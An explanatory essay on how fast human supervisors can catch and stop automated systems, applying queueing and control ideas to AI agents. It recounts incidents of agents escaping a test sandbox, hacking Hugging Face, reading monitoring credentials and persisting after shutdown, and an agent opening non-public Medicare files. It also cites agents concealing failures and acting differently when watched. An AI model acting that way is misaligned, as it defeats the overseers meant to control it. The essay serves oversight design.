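The simplest model assumes one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random and independently, at an average rate of λ an hour. Review times also vary at random, with an exponential distribution, and the reviewer can clear μ requests an hour on average. Nobody withdraws a request. If λ is less than μ, the mean total time from request to decision is

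1/(μ − λ)

For a reviewer who clears 30 an hour, or one every two minutes:

| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean total time | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| 31 | 100% | No limit | Keeps growing |

Increasing the load from 27 to 29 requests an hour adds 7% to the work but triples the average time a request takes. At 31 an hour, the backlog grows by about one request an hour in the long run. Even at 27 an hour, one request in 20 takes more than an hour.

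The cause is random variation, because the reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet spell for use in a busy one. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean total time at 29 requests an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 31, but the reviewer could still handle no more than 30 requests an hour. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the mean to 2.6 minutes at the same request rate.

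A reviewer with a growing backlog can also clear it by looking less carefully. Cutting the review from two minutes per request to one doubles the capacity to 60 an hour, and the mean total time at 31 requests an hour drops from unlimited to about two minutes. Everyone waiting notices the improvement, but the extra mistakes are harder to see. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of these in two minutes but only 60% in one. Four times as many harmful requests then get through, but that is still only about one every two working weeks, so it could take months before anyone connected them with the faster reviews.

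Hospitals have long used a similar gate, software that interrupts doctors with warnings about the drugs they prescribe. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many overrides were probably right, because the warnings were often irrelevant. But someone who dismisses nine warnings out of ten is likely to miss a serious one eventually, just as Mackworth's observers missed rare signals.

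The usual remedy is to send the reviewer fewer requests. If 60 requests arrive an hour and automatic caps can safely clear 80% of them, the reviewer sees only 12 an hour. Even if the reviewer spends the full two minutes on each, the mean total time, including waiting, is a little over three minutes. Managers can also slip in a few requests that ought to fail and count how many the reviewer catches. Approvals should expire, because the situation the reviewer judged may no longer exist after an hour in the queue.

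An approval gate suits actions that are rare, serious and able to wait. It does harm on an unstable plant, because waiting for approval adds delay to every correction.

### Who sets the limits?

One could object that this merely moves the problem, because the slow person who no longer has to react in milliseconds must still choose the threshold, cap or safe boundary, and may choose badly.

Limits can be wrong, but setting one is much easier than intervening in real time. Someone who sets a limit has days instead of seconds, and can test it on old records and ask for a second opinion. They also need to understand far less about how the system might fail. Knight's staff could have set a limit without foreseeing that an abandoned function would restart on one server. They only had to decide how large an unexplained position the firm could afford, and they had already written that number down.

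The remaining problem is whether whoever sets the limits learns fast enough. Setting limits is itself an outer feedback loop, with incidents as its measurements. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on leftover test data. The SEC found that the firm fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight had almost ten months to do so before its much larger loss. After the flash crash, by contrast, regulators approved the first automatic pauses for individual shares within five weeks.

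Limits also go out of date. A cap that assumes someone can stop the machine within 30 minutes is wrong once there is no night shift. If the volume of legitimate work doubles every six months, a cap that nobody revises for a year ends up four times too tight, and staff will be tempted to remove it. A supervisor should therefore review limits several times faster than the conditions they depend on change, for the same reason that an inner loop has to be several times faster than an outer one.

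Chernobyl's operators were able to switch off automatic shutdown circuits on the night of the accident, so who may loosen a limit matters as much as who sets it. A sensible rule is to let anyone on duty tighten a limit or stop the machine at once, but to require a second person and some time for thought before a limit is loosened.

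## Applying the conditions to AI agents

A spending cap works on any program that can spend money, even if no one knows how the program makes its decisions, but calculating a delay margin requires a model of the plant. Whether a method needs such a model largely determines which of the earlier results apply to an AI agent that runs code, sends messages or changes records by itself.

### What carries over

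A supervisor can compare the delay with the speed of harm without knowing the system's unstable pole. The simplest way is to count the actions an agent could take before anyone stopped it. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days in its technical report, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is one action every 22 seconds on average, so a supervisor with a total delay of half an hour would be about 80 actions behind.

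The relevant delay runs from the harmful act until the stop takes effect on every copy of the agent. It includes the time an alert goes unread, such as over a weekend, and the time people spend arguing about what it means.

Irreversible actions still need to be checked before an agent takes them, and reviewers have to clear approval requests faster than agents send them. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the requests without adding any reviewers.

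### The Hugging Face attack

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and was running the agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test tasks. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

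| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the cybersecurity test, but staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI opens an incident and takes the affected system offline |
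| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
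| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the attack by linking several signals. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", while the first confirmed leak was on the Saturday before. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents went from a first foothold to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so responders had less than that time to stop them before they gained this control. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

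Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It says AI tools did this in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it had to switch to a model it ran itself, a source of delay that few delay budgets would have included.

Attribution took until 20 July, nine days after the first leak, and was partly luck. While investigating a 19 July alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that the company had already done so because of the attack.

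The most harmful delay was probably in deciding what to do. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and responders had investigated it, so faster detection wouldn't have helped unless someone had acted on the alert. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

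Stopping the agents also took time. On 19 July, the first attempts to stop the tests came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Less than halfway through that period, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another copy running.

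OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, this would have meant a pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. But these are only targets, and they don't include the time monitors take to detect the activity.

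The company also says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it developed those monitors knowing what had happened, and a detection time means little without a false alarm rate. Staff would also have had to respond differently than they did on 27 June.

Two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour independently. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the June warning and the response on 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

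### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

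Emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament on 23 November show how the time was spent. The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except for the entry on the report to the cyber security centre, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
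| From that record to OpenAI's email to the responsible agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | 35.5 hours |
| From reading it to the first technical checks | 3 days, over a weekend |
| From the email's arrival to a report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 5 days |
| From the email's arrival to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days |

The first two intervals add up to 83 days. (The widely reported figure of 84 counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email.)

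Detection and attribution happened together in this case, because OpenAI found the access in its own records while reviewing billions of past runs. The government's systems missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. The agent got into the portal between about four and five in the morning, so none of the reviews in the table could have stopped it. Prompt notification would still have mattered, because until the email arrived the agency had no warning of a weakness that someone else could have used.

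OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes. A daily check should find a message within 24 hours, but this one went unread for 35.5 hours.

### Where the control analogy fails

To measure an unstable pole, an engineer disturbs the plant slightly, many times, and checks that the deviation grows at the same rate each time. With an agent, it isn't clear what the deviation would be. For example, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, which is 5.4 doublings from a single server. Dividing the time this took by 5.4 would give an unreliable doubling time, because two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential, and one stolen password can give access to forty machines at once.

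An agent can also change between measurements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that a sample of a system's behaviour can stand for the rest. But an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has modified it. The review includes no measurements of agents, and it leaves open how to test whether people can supervise them.

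An agent's failure rate can also depend heavily on its setting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it covers the combined effect of the whole setting. It suggests that a failure rate measured in one setting may be useless in another. An agent may also respond to signs that someone is watching, so tests under observation could underestimate how often it misbehaves unobserved.

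A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its actions has a weaker kind of measurement than an observer gets from sensors on the plant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work showing that agents sometimes report reasoning that didn't drive their actions, or conceal failures. Logs that the agent can't write to are more trustworthy, provided it can't get the logging system's credentials.

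Finally, an agent can do serious harm in one step, which leaves no intervention window at all.

The control results can still suggest what to ask about an agent and provide rough magnitudes:

| Result | Question about an agent | What prevents a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable pole times delay, pτ | How far could harm spread before a correction arrives? | The growth rate is unknown, and harm may jump instead of growing |
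| Delay margin | Would acting on an old picture make things worse? | Calculating it needs a model of how the agent responds to correction |
| Detection delay, ln γ / I | How many actions would pass before the evidence was convincing? | The signs of a new kind of fault are unknown, and successive actions aren't independent |
| Rate × harm per act × time to stop | What is the most we could lose? | The caps must hold, and someone must know the largest harm one act can do |
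| Mean time in a queue, 1/(μ − λ) | Can reviewers keep up? | Agents may send requests in bursts, and tired reviewers miss more |

The last two rows need no theory of how the agent chooses its actions, so they are the safest to use.

### Can people keep up?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce actions and explanations faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying close attention, and relying on the agent weakens the skills they need to catch its mistakes. The paper extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents. Its evidence comes from other people's studies, including one in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues make a plausible case that review gets worse, but they don't measure how quickly this happens or how many actions a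 person can check in an hour.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent does, but only 6 did so for points at which someone could stop it, and 2 for ways to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with unusually full technical detail, and a company may have controls that it doesn't describe in public. So the count shows what developers write about, but can't show how many agents lack a stopping point. They also argue that a checkpoint should come before a payment or message because these actions can't be undone, and this argument doesn't depend on the count.

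The *50% time horizon*, a popular measure of agents' abilities, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, stress that this isn't how long an agent can safely run unattended. An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the figure doesn't measure when a failure starts or how much damage it does.

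### Setting rules in advance, or slowing the agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving most of the supervisor's work to before and after the agent acts. The supervisor first specifies rules and values for the agent to follow, and conditions under which it must hand a decision back. After the agent has acted, the supervisor inspects the results and revises the rules. In the paper's example, an agent handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but checking only overall patterns would miss a breach of confidentiality.

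The proposal resembles the slow outer loop in the previous section and draws on Sheridan's account of supervisory control. But Baum and colleagues use Sheridan's division of the supervisor's work rather than equations, and their argument is philosophical, with no experiment. They point out that Sheridan's framework came from physical systems where it is clear whether the machine has done what it should. A rule such as "Keep unpublished work confidential" is much harder to enforce than an altitude limit, because someone has to decide which messages break it.

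Another approach is to adapt the system to the people supervising it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) calls for "ability matching", which means designing a system's interface and operation to suit the way people think. It recommends letting AI handle routine work by itself, requiring supervision when the risk is moderate and leaving the final decision to people when the risk is high. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses at important points. Neither paper tests whether people catch more mistakes when an agent works more slowly.

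The control results give a clearer reason to slow an agent down. If harm accumulates with each action, halving the rate of actions halves the harm during any delay. In the fault-detection example, slowing the plant gained more time than any other single change. But a slow agent can still delete the only copy of a file, and running twice as many agents cancels the benefit of halving each one's speed. Limiting the total rate of consequential actions across all agents avoids the second problem and leaves harmless work at full speed.

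Regulators face the same mismatch over longer periods. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems whose boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release. They consider the Act's oversight duties poorly suited to agents meant to work largely without people, and occasional monitoring inadequate. This is a legal analysis, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

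None of the works discussed here reports a measured pole, delay margin or intervention window for an AI agent. They support earlier checks and tighter limits in general, but anyone who needs a number for a particular deployment has to work it out from that deployment.

### A worked deployment

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent for ten hours a day. One reviewer takes three minutes per check on average, so they can complete 20 checks an hour. The figures are invented.

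| Action | Number an hour | Can the shop undo it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 300 | It changes nothing, but could reveal private data | Automatic limit |
| Send a customer a message | 60 | No, but a correction usually helps | Automatic limit, then review of a sample |
| Refund up to $200 | 30 | Rarely | Automatic limit |
| Change a delivery address | 10 | Yes, for at least 4 hours | Later review of every change |
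| Refund over $200, or delete an account | 6 | No | Prior approval |

Approving everything except the lookups would mean 106 checks an hour, enough to keep more than five reviewers busy without a break. The shop can instead decide based on how long it has to undo each kind of action. If a review fits comfortably within that time, the agent can go ahead and someone can check afterwards. If the shop can't undo the action but can cap the total loss at an amount it can afford, an automatic limit is enough. All other actions need approval beforehand.

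The approvals and address changes together require 16 checks an hour, which keeps the reviewer busy 80% of the time. If approvals go first, and arrivals and review times are random as assumed in the previous section, an approval takes about 6 minutes on average and an address check about 20, including the wait. The reviewer will almost always reach an address change well before the 4 hours are up.

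For small refunds, suppose the payment system allows at most 40 an hour. A manager checks the total hourly and needs up to another 30 minutes to stop the agent, so the most the shop could lose is

40 × 1.5 × $200 = $12,000

If the company can afford to lose only $5,000, even checking every 15 minutes isn't enough, because it could still lose $6,000 between checks. A better safeguard is a limit that stops refunds automatically once they total $5,000 since the last check. Normal refunds average $40 each and total about $1,200 an hour, so the limit should seldom interrupt legitimate work. With this limit, the loss between checks no longer depends on how quickly anyone responds. However, a manager who resets the total without reviewing the refunds allows another $5,000 in refunds.

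Software restricts lookups and messages to the customer whose case is open. At the end of each day, someone reads a random sample of 20 of the 600 messages. If 5% of messages are faulty, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty message. At 1%, the chance is 18%, so the reader finds common faults within a day or two but may take a week to find a rarer one.

The arrangement stops working if the business grows without adding reviewing capacity. With three times as many customers, there would be 18 approvals an hour. Even if someone else checked the addresses, each approval would take half an hour on average. The shop would need a second reviewer before it grew that much.

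The table also covers only the actions the shop expects. A similar table for the agent that researched medical spending would probably have listed only reading public data. The shop should therefore give its agent permission for only the listed actions, and keep the limits in systems that the agent can't change. Any attempt to do something else should pause the agent until a person has reviewed the attempt. False alarms matter little here because customers only wait longer, but pausing an agent that orders urgent medicines could do harm.

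The 30-minute stopping time is an assumption, so the shop should test it, preferably on a weekend and without warning the staff. The test should run until every copy of the agent has stopped. If that takes three hours, the $5,000 limit still holds, but the shop has to recalculate every limit that relies on someone stopping the agent within 30 minutes.
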